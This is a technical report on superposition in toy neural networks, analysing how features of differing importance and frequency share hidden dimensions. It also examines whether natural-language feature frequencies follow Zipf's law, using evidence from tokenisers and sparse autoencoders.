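Scherlis and colleagues draw a phase diagram for six features and three neurons. Five features have importance 1, and the diagram shows how much capacity the sixth receives as its importance V and the sparsity shared by all six features vary. For these sizes, their general formulas imply that the sixth feature is ignored when V is below 10/(3k+1) and gets a dedicated dimension when V is above 5(k−1)/(2k+4).

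| Frequency p | Kurtosis k | Ignored below V = | Dedicated above V = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

As features become rarer, the lower boundary approaches zero, so even a very unimportant feature eventually receives some capacity. The upper boundary never rises above 2.5. At high kurtosis, the capacities of shared features are nearly proportional to their importances, and a feature 2.5 times as important as each of the five others would receive 2.5/7.5 of the three dimensions, or one dimension.

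At p = 0.6 and V = 1, the boundaries meet at a critical point. Returns there are constant and equal for all features, so every division that uses all three dimensions has the same loss. With denser features, the sixth feature's capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as V passes 1. With sparser features, it rises continuously from 0 to 1 across the shared band. The authors compare this to a physical system in which a line of discontinuous changes gives way to a continuous transition, but they note differences, such as the sharp corners in the marginal gain at the edges of the shared region. The diagram they obtained from trained networks agreed with the calculated one.

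Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" to mean a discontinuous switch of the best solution, and only the dense part of this diagram contains one. A feature begins to receive capacity at one boundary of the shared region and first has a full dimension at the other, but its capacity changes continuously across both. A diagram with three clearly separated outcomes is therefore not in itself evidence that the best solution jumps between them.

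### Why capacity sticks at one half in the autoencoder

To find out how much of the diagram depends on the model, Scherlis and colleagues trained both their own network and Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder with square, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth approximation of ReLU) activations. In their own model, they changed the activation function in both the network and the target. They also compared six features in three dimensions with six in five.

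Their own model gave the same general shape with all three functions. The change from ignored to dedicated was sharp when features were only mildly sparse, and smoother, with a shared region, when they were sparser. The autoencoder's shared region was wider than in their model, and in a large part of the diagram the feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2 instead of rising steadily with importance. With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder also shared a feature that was orders of magnitude more important than any other.

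Each feature in an antipodal pair has a capacity of 1/2. Elhage and colleagues had already found a plateau at this value in their network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They divided the number of dimensions by the approximate number of represented features and plotted the result against sparsity. The curve was "sticky" at 1 and 1/2. Individual features also clustered at capacities of 3/4 (tetrahedron), 2/3 (triangle), 2/5 (pentagon) and 3/8 (square antiprism).

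The geometry of fully used networks, whose capacities add up to exactly m, helps explain the difference. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the features in such a network fall into blocks that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces. The capacities in each block add up to its number of dimensions, and within a block a feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its direction. An antipodal pair is a block of two features in one dimension. In the quadratic model, all shared features belong to one large block, which can divide its dimensions among them in any proportions. Block size matters for interpretability because small blocks make it possible to choose neurons that each respond to only a few features, whereas every neuron in a large block responds to many.

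In a one-dimensional pair, the first feature's capacity is ‖W_1‖²/(‖W_1‖² + ‖W_2‖²), so it can differ from 1/2 only if the two lengths differ. The autoencoder must return each stored feature at its original scale, which requires a length of about 1 regardless of importance, so both features have a capacity of about 1/2. In the quadratic model, the squared length should be close to v_i, so a more important feature has a longer direction and a larger capacity. This explanation agrees with the paper's suggestion that a single large block would constrain the lengths too much for the autoencoder.

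The losses of antipodal pairs also show why the autoencoder shares very important features in three dimensions but not in five (derived here). Suppose one feature has importance r and the other five have importance 1. In three dimensions, six features form exactly three pairs. If the important feature takes a dimension for itself, the other five have to fit into two, and if they can only form pairs, the network must ignore one of them. Keeping all three pairs has the lower loss when

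p²(1 + r)/6 < p/3 − p²/4

which means r < 2/p − 5/2. At p = 0.01, the important feature should share its dimension until it is nearly 200 times as important as the others. Arranging the other five as a pentagon would reduce this figure to roughly 70, but that is still far above the limit of 2.5 in the quadratic model. In five dimensions, the network can give the important feature a dimension, give three others one each and pair the last two. That is better than pairing the important feature as soon as r exceeds 1.

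The two models also give different results for features of equal importance. In the quadratic model with k above 3, every feature receives the same capacity, m/n, so none is ignored, however many there are. But Guo and colleagues found that a narrow ReLU network represents only some of the features. It still represents more features than it has dimensions, so these features are in superposition. The network represents all features only above a critical width, which grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features per input.

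Under the allocation rule, this suggests that returns to capacity in the ReLU autoencoder increase at first and diminish only later. A very small share of a dimension barely reduces a feature's loss, so concentrating capacity on fewer features gives a lower total loss. This is probably because interference adds more to the loss in the autoencoder than in the quadratic model. A positive overlap in the autoencoder can cause an error when only one of the two features is active, whereas an overlap of either sign in the quadratic model causes an error only when both are active. Some positive overlaps are unavoidable once there are more than 2m directions.

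### Geometric and power-law importance

The quadratic model makes it possible to change how importance falls with rank while keeping everything else the same. Elhage and colleagues used geometric decay in their experiments with many features of unequal importance. With a power law, importance falls steeply among the first few features and then increasingly slowly, leaving a long tail of features with similar importance. All calculations in this comparison are derived here from the capacity formula, not taken from published results, and they describe optimal solutions rather than trained networks.

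Suppose every feature has frequency p = 0.01, so k = 180 and the importances in the shared band span a factor of 89.5. If v_i = 0.7^i, each step down in rank multiplies importance by 0.7, so the band spans 12.6 steps and contains about 13 features wherever it begins. If v_i = 1/i, importance falls by a factor of 89.5 when rank increases by the same factor, so a band that begins near rank 4 ends near rank 400.

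We find the numbers by choosing λ so that the capacities add up to the width m. When importance falls as 0.7^i, the shared features always occupy three dimensions in total, and the other m − 3 go to dedicated features. When importance falls as 1/i, shared features occupy most of the dimensions.

| Width m | 0.7^i: dedicated | 0.7^i: shared | 1/i: dedicated | 1/i: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 13 | 1 | 107 |
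| 20 | 17 | 13 | 4 | 399 |
| 100 | 97 | 13 | 22 | about 1,960 |

These figures assume that there are enough features to fill the band. Under geometric decay, the proportion of features that share dimensions falls as the network gets wider. Most represented features share at m = 5, but only 13 of 110 do at m = 100. Under 1/i decay, the proportion hardly changes with width. The number of dedicated features is about m divided by ln((k−1)/2), which is between a fifth and a quarter of m at this sparsity.

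Capacity is very uneven within the band. For 0.7^i and m = 5, the third feature has a capacity of 0.94, the fifth 0.46 and the fifteenth only 0.002. For 1/i and m = 20, the fifth feature has a capacity of 0.90 and the hundredth 0.03. When features are this rare, even that 0.03 avoids about three quarters of the loss from ignoring the hundredth feature.

For other decay rates, the size of the band is:

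- **Geometric decay**, v_i = q^i: about ln((k−1)/2) / ln(1/q) features.
- **Power law**, v_i = i^(−α): a ratio of ((k−1)/2)^(1/α) between the last and first ranks.

Sparsity therefore affects the two cases differently. Making features ten times rarer adds between six and seven features to the band for 0.7^i, but multiplies the ratio of ranks for 1/i by about ten. That ratio also depends on the exponent. At p = 0.01, it is about 9.5 for α = 2 and about 8,000 for α = 1/2. Slower geometric decay gives a longer band (about 43 features for 0.9^i), but the band still does not lengthen as the width increases.

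How quickly importance falls from one feature to the next affects the division even with only 80 features. The larger experiment of Elhage and colleagues had 80 features, 20 dimensions and importances of 0.9^i. For these settings at p = 0.01, the quadratic formula gives 11 features with dedicated dimensions, 43 that share dimensions and 26 that are ignored. Replacing 0.9^i with 1/i gives 5 dedicated, 75 shared and none ignored. The eightieth feature has a fifth of the sixteenth feature's importance under 1/i, but only about a thousandth under 0.9^i.

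### How far the numbers apply to the autoencoder

The importance v_i in the quadratic model multiplies the feature's contribution to the target, so ignoring the feature adds (k−1)v_i² to the loss, whereas the importance I_i in the autoencoder multiplies the squared error directly. Matching the relative losses from ignoring features would therefore require v_i = √I_i. At p = 0.01, the band for I_i = 0.7^i would then contain about 25 features instead of 13, and the ratio of ranks for I_i = 1/i would be about 8,000 instead of 90.

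Comparisons with the autoencoder do not settle which reading is better. In the quadratic model, two features share one dimension at p = 0.01 if the less important feature has at least 0.011 times the other's importance. The corresponding threshold in the autoencoder is 0.005 in terms of I_i, which is fairly close, and 0.071 in terms of √I_i, which is further away. The twenty-feature experiment favours the square root. With v_i = 0.7^i and five dimensions, the formula gives the top two features dedicated dimensions however rare all the features become, but the trained autoencoder shares even its most important features at high sparsity. With v_i = √(0.7^i), the formula gives one dedicated feature, 12 shared and 7 ignored at p = 0.1, and all twenty shared at p = 0.01.

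The feature counts in the table are therefore not predictions for the autoencoder. The contrast between a fixed number of shared features and a fixed ratio of ranks is more robust, because taking square roots keeps a geometric sequence geometric and a power law a power law.

The quadratic model probably also overstates how many features can share space. Its output is a single number, so it only has to output the correct total and doesn't have to identify which feature was active. For 1/i and m = 20, it packs 399 features into 16 dimensions. In a ReLU autoencoder, at most 32 directions in 16 dimensions can avoid positive overlaps, and every further feature adds errors on inputs where only one feature is active. The autoencoder will therefore probably ignore part of the long tail that the quadratic model represents.

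Finally, the formula uses one kurtosis for all features. Importance can vary with a feature's rank but frequency cannot, so the comparison covers only a power law in importance.

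## What changes when some features occur more often than others?

When features differ in frequency as well as importance, treating a common feature as just a more important one can be misleading. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which trains the toy model on power-law frequencies (discussed in a later section), orders its features by their "frequency or importance rank", using a single ranking for both.

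If the network ignores a rare feature, the feature's frequency and importance affect the loss in nearly the same way, because the loss from ignoring it depends only on their product. Once the network stores the feature, their effects differ, because frequency also determines how often the feature disturbs the outputs of others.

### Two features with different frequencies

The two-feature network is the simplest case that shows the difference. Its features have importances I_1 and I_2 and frequencies p_1 and p_2. The results in this subsection are derived here unless a source is named.

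If the network drops feature 2, the loss is

L_drop = I_2(p_2/3 − p_2²/4)

If it stores both features as an antipodal pair, the earlier calculation carries over, except that both are now active on a fraction p_1p_2 of inputs, so

L_share = p_1p_2(I_1 + I_2)/6

Both losses contain the factor p_2. After dividing by it, sharing beats dropping feature 2 when

p_1(I_1 + I_2)/6 < I_2(1/3 − p_2/4)

Setting p_1 = p_2 gives back the equal-frequency boundary. If feature 2 is rare, the term p_2/4 is negligible and the condition becomes

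p_1 < 2I_2/(I_1 + I_2)

The frequency of feature 2, p_2, cancels because halving it halves both the benefit of storing the feature and the number of inputs on which the two features collide. Whether a rare feature can share a dimension depends instead on how often its partner is active.

The table gives the highest partner frequency p_1 at which sharing still wins, with I_1 = 1.

| Importance I_2 | p_2 = 0.5 | p_2 = 0.1 | p_2 = 0.001 |
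|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

When an extra feature has a tenth of the first feature's importance and both are active on 30% of inputs, the network ignores the extra feature. If both become rarer, as they do along the sparsity axis of the published phase diagrams, they eventually share a dimension. If only the extra feature becomes rarer, the network still ignores it, even at one input in a million, because the first feature's frequency of 30% is above the 18% limit for sharing. If only the first feature becomes rarer, falling to 1%, the two share. In this example, increasing sparsity therefore leads to sharing because it makes the first feature rarer.

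The same formula shows that two features with equal products of importance and frequency can have different outcomes. Suppose the partner has I_1 = 1 and p_1 = 0.3, and compare two candidates for the place opposite it:

| Candidate | Loss if dropped | Loss if shared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_2 = 1, p_2 = 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0010 | Shared |
| I_2 = 0.1, p_2 = 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.0055 | Ignored |

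Dropping either candidate raises the loss by about the same amount. But the second interferes with the partner ten times as often as the first does, and most of the resulting error is in the partner's output, which has a weight of 1 in the loss.

Guo and colleagues make a related comparison for features of equal importance. They start from m orthogonal features and add one more, pointing opposite one of them. This lowers the loss in proportion to the new feature's frequency and raises it in proportion to the probability that both features in the pair are active. For independent, rarely active features, they conclude that the net effect is always a lower loss, which agrees with the top row of the first table.

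The small term p_2/4 assumes that a dropped feature's bias equals the feature's mean, but they report that these biases typically settle below zero in their trained networks. The feature's output is then zero on every input, so the gradient on its bias vanishes and training cannot correct it. The loss from dropping feature 2 becomes I_2p_2/3, and p_2 cancels exactly from the sharing condition. The difference is negligible for rare features, but it will matter for features that are active most of the time.

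Sharing must also beat dropping feature 1. By the same steps, it does so when

p_2(I_1 + I_2)/6 < I_1(1/3 − p_1/4)

If this fails while sharing still beats dropping feature 2, feature 2 gets the dimension to itself. When feature 2 is much the more important of the two, that happens at roughly

p_2I_2 > I_1(2 − 3p_1/2)

Here the product of frequency and importance does determine whether a feature gets a dedicated dimension. If its partner has importance 1 and frequency 0.1, a feature active on 10% of inputs needs an importance of about 18, and one active on 1% needs about 184. At equal importance, feature 2 would have to be active on more than 92% of inputs. Higher frequency can give a feature a dedicated dimension only in extreme cases, because frequency cannot exceed 1, while importance has no upper limit.

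### A separate kurtosis for each feature

We can use the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues to check whether this pattern holds when many features compete. The model represents sparsity by the kurtosis k, and we derive the extension to unequal values of k here.

The inputs stay independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, but feature i now has its own kurtosis k_i. With the best bias, the expected loss is

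L = Σ_i (k_i−1)(‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

Only the first sum changes, because the interference between two features depends on their variances, which are still 1, and not on their kurtoses. The minimisation can therefore still be done one feature at a time, with a common λ. A feature is dedicated if v_i > λ and ignored if v_i < 2λ/(k_i−1), provided k_i is above 3. All shared features still satisfy ‖W_i‖² = λC_i, so the weight matrix that the solution requires still exists.

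These thresholds use inputs rescaled to variance 1, which hides part of the effect of frequency. Suppose the original features have active values from one common distribution with mean 0 and kurtosis κ, which is 9/5 for uniform values. Feature i then has

- kurtosis k_i = κ/p_i, as before
- variance proportional to p_i, so rescaling it to 1 turns a coefficient I_i on the original squared feature into v_i ∝ p_iI_i

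The coefficient I_i plays the part of importance here, though, as before, it multiplies the feature's contribution to the target and not its squared error. Writing Λ for λ after the same change of units, the thresholds become

dedicated if p_iI_i > Λ

ignored if I_i < 2Λ/(κ − p_i)

The upper threshold depends on the product of a feature's frequency, p_i, and its importance. In the lower threshold, p_i appears only as a small correction to κ, so for rare features that threshold depends almost entirely on importance. The two-feature autoencoder gave the same result.

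In a large network, changing one feature barely affects Λ. The table holds it at 0.1 and uses uniform active values.

| Frequency p_i | Ignored below I_i = | Dedicated above I_i = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.112 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.111 | 100 |

As a feature becomes rarer, it shares a dimension over a wider range of importance. The importance it needs for a dedicated dimension rises in proportion to 1/p_i, while the importance it needs to be stored at all falls slightly.

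Within the band, the capacity of a rare feature is approximately

C_i ≈ p_i(I_i/Λ − 2/κ)

so among equally important features, capacity is nearly proportional to frequency. This refers to capacity computed on the rescaled inputs. On the original inputs the fractions would differ, but ignored and dedicated features would be the same ones, because rescaling a feature changes neither a zero direction nor one that is orthogonal to all others.

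This solution does not drop a feature merely because it is rare. Suppose five equally important features share two dimensions, four of them active on 5% of inputs and the fifth on 0.05%. The formula gives the fifth feature about 0.005 of a dimension, which is enough to avoid roughly 90% of the loss from ignoring it. In the ReLU autoencoder, by contrast, a sufficiently rare fifth feature gets no direction.

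### False activations and the pentagon

The frequency of a rare feature cancelled out in both calculations because interference caused errors only when two features were active together. In the autoencoder, that condition holds for antipodal pairs. With more than two features per dimension, however, some overlaps must be positive, and one active feature is then enough to cause an error.

Suppose features i and j have directions with a positive overlap c = W_i·W_j, and the bias is zero. Whenever j is active and i is not, output i should be zero but equals cx_j. For rare features with uniform values, this false activation adds about I_ip_jc²/3 to the loss. Storing feature i avoids a loss of only about I_ip_i/3. Summing over all features j that overlap positively with i, storage can pay only if

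Σ_j p_jc_ij² < p_i

This condition (derived here) depends on the frequency of feature i but not on its importance, because importance scales both sides equally. The benefit shrinks as the feature becomes rarer, while the rate of false activations depends on how often its neighbours occur. If a feature has one neighbour that is a hundred times as frequent, their overlap can be at most 0.1. A negative bias relaxes this limit.

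Elhage and colleagues tested a case of this kind with five features in two dimensions. All importances were 1. With every feature active on 5% of inputs, the directions formed a regular pentagon. They then varied the frequency of one feature and left the other four alone:

- When the feature became more frequent, the other directions moved away from it and left it more space.
- When it became rarer, the others moved towards it and its space shrank.
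- When it became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed. The other four features formed two antipodal pairs, and the rare feature's direction went to zero.

The collapse is a phase change in the sense used earlier, because the loss curves of the two arrangements cross. Elhage and colleagues saw this directly in their repeated training runs. Gradient descent works poorly with only two hidden dimensions, so they fitted each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. The discarded runs had often settled in the other arrangement, so they showed its loss beyond the point where that arrangement stopped being the best.

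A calculation derived here, which counts only inputs with one active feature, shows why the collapse occurs and how much the pentagon depends on the bias. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31. With directions of length 1 and zero bias, each active feature causes false outputs in its two neighbours, with an average loss of 0.064. At equal frequencies, the pentagon's total loss is 95% of the loss from dropping one feature and storing the other four as pairs. If one feature became about 6% less frequent, dropping it would give the lower loss.

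With the best shared length and bias, about 1.17 and −0.28, the average loss per active feature falls to 0.016. This is consistent with the negative biases and lengthened directions that Elhage and colleagues observed in their pentagons. The regular pentagon now has a higher loss than the two pairs only when the fifth feature is about a fifth as frequent as the others, or active on roughly 1% of inputs in their experiment. This threshold is only an estimate. A pentagon that deforms can keep the lower loss at lower frequencies than a regular one can. The calculation also ignores features that are active together, although at a frequency of 5% about one in five active features occurs alongside another.

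Whether the network represents a rare feature depends on how many other features it already represents. Its rarity hardly matters if there is a free place opposite another feature. Once all 2m such places are taken, every further feature causes false activations, and representing the rarest feature reduces the loss least.

For larger networks, Guo and colleagues analyse small differences in frequency around a solution in which all features are equally frequent, equally important and represented. They let each feature have its own length, bias and share of space, where the shares add up to the width m. The noise that a feature receives from the others varies inversely with its share. A slightly more frequent feature then gets

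- more space, and therefore less noise
- a less negative bias
- a shorter direction

The last two follow from the first, because a feature that receives less noise needs less filtering. The first agrees with the deformed pentagon and the quadratic formula.

The same expansion shows that, for a given average frequency, unequal frequencies lower the total loss by an amount proportional to the sum of the squared deviations from that average. It applies only if every deviation is small compared with the average. When Guo and colleagues trained networks whose most frequent feature was about five times as frequent as the average, the three changes were in the predicted directions but smaller than the expansion predicted.

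### Jain's four pairings of sparsity and importance

The pentagon experiment changes one feature at a time. Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, varied the sparsity of all features at once. The work appeared as a post on the forum LessWrong and took up a question from a published list of open problems in interpretability. Jain used the network of Elhage and colleagues with five features in two dimensions, and again with 80 features in 20 dimensions. He tried four pairings:

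1. The most important feature is the most frequent, and frequency falls along with importance.
2. The most important feature is the rarest, and frequency rises as importance falls.
3. Frequencies are random with respect to importance.
4. All features are equally important, and only their frequencies differ.

For each of the four pairings, he trained eight networks that differed only in their random seed. The small networks represented at most four of the five features, and often about three, whereas all five can be represented when sparsity is uniform and high enough.

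For the larger networks, Jain estimated the number of represented features from the Frobenius norm of W, which is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Elhage and colleagues had used the square of this norm as a rough count, since each represented feature contributes about 1 to it and each ignored feature about 0. Jain's figures appear to be unsquared, because if they were squares, even the largest would mean fewer than eight features in 20 dimensions, where a network can store 20 without interference. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, which convert his norms into approximate counts.

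| Setting (80 features, 20 dimensions) | Frobenius norm | Approximate features | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sparsity | 7.55 | 57 | 2.9 |
| 1. Important features frequent | 4.98 | 25 | 1.2 |
| 2. Important features rare | 6.6 | 44 | 2.2 |
| 3. Random | 5.75 | 33 | 1.7 |
| 4. Equal importance | 6.43 | 41 | 2.1 |

The counts are rough because directions in a crowded network can be longer than 1, but the four pairings differ greatly, and in the direction the derivations suggest. In pairing 1, the features with the largest products of frequency and importance have much larger products than the rest. They also make bad partners, because they are often active and errors in their outputs are weighted heavily. Jain found the fewest represented features and the least sharing in this pairing, with dedicated dimensions for the more important features. In pairing 2, the important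 features are rare, which lowers their products and makes them good partners. Every represented feature in this pairing shared its dimension.

Jain infers from the gap between the first row and the others that a network will most likely always represent more features when sparsity is uniform. The baseline in the first row is too weak to support this. His table labels it "Instance of lowest sparsity" without giving the value. Taken literally, the label means the densest of several uniform settings, but a network trained on fully dense features would store about 20 of them and have a norm near 4.5, so the baseline must have been fairly sparse. Jain gives no sparsity values for the four pairings either. Their features may have been active more often on average, in which case the gap would reflect the amount of sparsity as well as its unevenness.

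A fair comparison between even and uneven frequencies would keep the average number of active features per input the same. Guo and colleagues do this in much larger networks with power-law frequencies, discussed later, and they too find that uneven frequencies leave more features unrepresented at a given width. But their loss falls as frequencies become more uneven, so a network can represent fewer features and still reconstruct its inputs better.

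### Why were the most frequent features dropped?

In pairing 4, where importance was equal, the network left out the few *most* frequent features, and nearly all the features it represented were in superposition. Jain called this result "weird" and had not expected the network to omit those features. The pentagon experiment would suggest the opposite, since the rare feature disappears there.

Two readers offered explanations in comments on his post. Jake Ward suggested that if a feature is present on nearly every input, the network can predict it with a constant bias and does not need to store it. A commenter called mgfcatherall suggested that several sparser features fit into the space one frequent feature would take. Jain found the first idea plausible but replied that it did not explain why the effect appeared only when importance was equal.

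The loss from ignoring a feature provides a test of Ward's explanation. With the best bias, this loss is the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4 at importance 1. It rises with frequency up to p = 2/3 and then falls:

| Frequency p | Loss if ignored, output fixed at zero | Loss if ignored, best bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.083 |
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.098 |
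| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

The bias does reduce the loss from ignoring frequent features, by three quarters for a feature that is always active. But the remaining quarter is as large as the loss from ignoring a feature active on a third of inputs, and well above the loss from ignoring one active on a tenth. If the bias were the whole explanation, the network would still drop its rarest features first. Ward's argument would be complete for on/off features, because one that is always on never varies and a bias can reproduce it exactly, but a feature with values between 0 and 1 still varies when it is always active.

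Ward's explanation also requires the bias of a dropped frequent feature to settle near the feature's mean. The negative biases that Guo and colleagues observed add little loss for rare features, but for a feature active on 90% of inputs, an output stuck at zero would triple the loss compared with an output at the mean. Checking the biases would be the most direct test, but Jain does not report them.

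The commenter's argument about expense can be tested by adding the cost of sharing. Suppose a place is free opposite a stored feature with frequency q, and all importances are 1. The net benefit of putting a feature with frequency p there (derived here) is

p(1/3 − p/4 − q/3)

A feature's value as a partner is largest at p = 2(1 − q)/3 and negative above p = 4(1 − q)/3, where p is the partner's frequency and q is the stored feature's. If the stored feature is active on half of all inputs, its best partner is active on a third, and a partner active on more than two thirds does more harm than good. The variance alone peaks at p = 2/3, so interference lowers the frequency at which a partner is most valuable.

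A very frequent feature could still have a dimension to itself, but the loss may be lower if two moderately frequent features share that dimension instead. Giving an always-active feature its own dimension avoids a loss of 0.083. Storing two features with frequency p as an antipodal pair avoids a loss of 2p/3 − 5p²/6, which is more than 0.083 when p is between about 0.16 and 0.64. Above that range, the two features are active at the same time too often.

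To see whether these effects are strong enough to produce Jain's result, we can calculate the best arrangement of five features in two dimensions. Jain does not give his frequencies, so we use 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. We consider only dedicated dimensions and antipodal pairs. Where importance varies, each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before it.

| Pairing | Best arrangement, features named by frequency | Ignored |
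|---|---|---|
| 1. Important features frequent | 0.9 and 0.7 dedicated | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 |
| 2. Important features rare | Pairs 0.7 with 0.1 and 0.5 with 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4. Equal importance | Pairs 0.7 with 0.1 and 0.5 with 0.3 | 0.9 |

When all features are equally important, the network should drop the most frequent one, because the best arrangement that keeps it has a loss about 12% higher. The high loss from keeping a frequent feature can therefore explain why the network drops it, but the explanation also depends on the bias, which limits the loss from dropping the feature to less than 0.1. If the output for the dropped feature were fixed at zero instead, that loss would be 0.3 and the network should keep the feature.

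The other rows suggest an answer to Jain's objection. In pairing 1, the most frequent feature is also the most important, and its importance outweighs the disadvantage of storing it. In pairing 2, the calculation again drops the most frequent feature, but we would expect that anyway because the feature is also the least important. The effect of frequency is visible only when the features are equally important.

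The table also matches the broad pattern of Jain's results, with dedicated dimensions in pairing 1 and only shared ones in pairing 2. But his networks in pairing 1 also stored some less important features in superposition, which the calculation ignores. In pairing 2, an arrangement with one dedicated feature has a loss less than 2% higher than the best arrangement's, so slightly different importances could reverse their order.

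The main uncertainty is whether Jain's most frequent features were frequent enough. When all five frequencies are divided by ten, the same calculation shows the rarest feature being dropped and the most frequent being kept. The explanation therefore works only if some features are active on a large share of inputs, and Jain does not report in his post whether any were. He also does not report how long he trained the networks. With two hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to select the best of several runs, so some of Jain's networks may have stopped at a solution that was not the best.

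## Do the features of natural language follow a power law?

Jain chose the frequencies of his synthetic features. Researchers usually assume that the frequencies of natural language features fall as a power law, because word frequencies do. Counts of words and tokens support a power law over much of their range, but the evidence for features inside a network is indirect.

### Words and tokens

Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the word at rank r is proportional to r^(−α), with α near 1. At α = 1, the word at rank 1,000 is a thousandth as frequent as the most common word. The geometric decay 0.7^i falls a thousandfold in only about 20 ranks, and by rank 1,000 it has fallen by a factor of about 10^155.

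On a plot of log frequency against log rank, an exact power law is a straight line with slope −α. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, calls Zipf's law a "stylized fact", since real plots often have two stretches with different slopes. The line is least reliable at its two ends. Many rare words occur only once in a given collection of texts, so their measured frequency depends heavily on the sample. The most common words also deviate from the line, but sources disagree on the direction. According to Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, these words often occur more frequently than the law predicts. But *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) models the frequency of the English word at rank r as proportional to 1/(r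 + 2.7), which makes the top word only about 270 times as frequent as the word at rank 1,000, compared with 1,000 times under 1/r.

Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Berman and Stapleton find that token frequencies come closer to Zipf's law as merging continues. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports exponents close to 1 for four tokenisers on four text collections, counting a million tokens for each combination. The exponent still depends on the tokeniser. On the same held-out texts, *Length-MAX Tokenizer for Language Models* (2025) fits an exponent of 1.08 for byte-pair encoding and 0.95 for its own method.

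The tail of the token distribution is thinner than a single power law predicts. *Frequency-Ordered Tokenization for Better Text Compression* (2026) applies an OpenAI tokeniser to enwik8, a 100-megabyte sample of Wikipedia, and fits a power law with an exponent of 1.04. The paper gives the share of all tokens that falls within certain ranks. The last measured share below is the remainder.

| Token ranks | Share predicted at α = 1 | Share measured |
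|---|---|---|
| First 128 | 46% | 45.7% |
| 129 to 16,384 | 41% | 47.4% |
| Above 16,384 | 13% | 6.9% |

The fitted exponent of 1.04 lowers the prediction for the last row only to about 10% (calculated here). The tail is thin partly because a tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary and splits rarer words into more common pieces. *Pragmatic Constraint on Distributional Semantics* (2022) compares three tokenisation methods and finds that all follow Zipf's law only up to a limit on vocabulary size.

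Units can follow a power law without being meaningful. Berman and Stapleton cite a classic result that if all V characters in a random text are equally likely, its "words" follow a power law with exponent ln(V+1)/ln V, which is about 1.01 for 26 letters.

### Word frequency, feature frequency and importance

We can measure word frequencies by counting words in a collection of texts. To measure the frequency p_i of a network's features in the same way, we would need a list of those features and a test for when each is active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) note in *SynthSAEBench* that no such ground truth exists for language models.

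Word frequencies are a poor substitute for feature frequencies because features need not correspond to words. A feature for French text would be active on common and rare words alike, and a feature for the financial meaning of "bank" would be active on only some occurrences of that word.

Word and feature frequencies also have different totals. Word frequencies add up to 1 because each position in a text holds one word, while feature frequencies add up to the average number of active features, since many can be active at once. With 16,384 features, an average of 34 active and α = 1, the most frequent feature would need a probability of 3.3 (calculated here), which exceeds the maximum of 1. A power law with these values therefore has to flatten for the most frequent features, some of which would be active on nearly every input.

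Importance is even harder to measure. A language model's loss measures how well it predicts the next token and, unlike the toy model's loss, has no weights for individual features. The nearest equivalent is how much worse the predictions become when the network misrepresents a feature by a given amount. Estimating this requires finding the feature and then altering it, and Zipf's law does not imply how large the effect will be.

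### How often learned features fire

The best available estimates of feature frequency come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split another network's activations into many rarely active parts called latents. Some versions add a penalty for active latents to the reconstruction error, while others, called TopK, keep only the k largest latents on each token. Ideally each latent corresponds to one feature of the original network, so researchers can estimate the feature's frequency by counting how often the latent fires.

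Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. In the middle of the range, firing frequencies fell with exponents between 1.00 and 1.20. The rarest latents fired much less often than a power law predicts.

They counted firings on only 100,000 tokens, but that probably does not explain the drop. If the exponent were 1 throughout, even the rarest latent in the smallest autoencoder would fire about 40 times in the sample (calculated here). Training may instead have left some latents with little use.

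*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports a slower decline in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the exponent was 0.74 for an autoencoder with 16,000 latents and 0.57 for one with 32,000.

Autoencoders trained on text-retrieval models show a similar pattern. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 32,768 latents, with 16 active per token, and described the latents' frequencies as roughly Zipfian. The most common latents have similar frequencies, and after them frequency falls less steeply with rank than it does for words. They used a language model to label the latents and checked 500 of the labels by hand. About a third of the latents responded to a particular word form and a tenth to a narrow meaning, while most of the others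 responded to a broad topic. Most latents therefore don't correspond to a single word whose frequency could explain their own.

### How the method shapes the result

An autoencoder's designer fixes part of the distribution of firing frequencies in advance. In a TopK autoencoder with N latents, the average firing frequency is k/N. Peter and Søgaard increased k in step with N, so this average was 1/256 in all three of their autoencoders. If k stays the same while N doubles, the average firing frequency halves.

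The size of the dictionary (the set of latents) also determines where the tail ends. In the simplest model of Michaud and colleagues, the best use of N latents is to represent the N most frequent features, so rarer ones are not counted. Both studies of Gemma found a shallower decline in larger dictionaries, so the measured exponent depends partly on the autoencoder.

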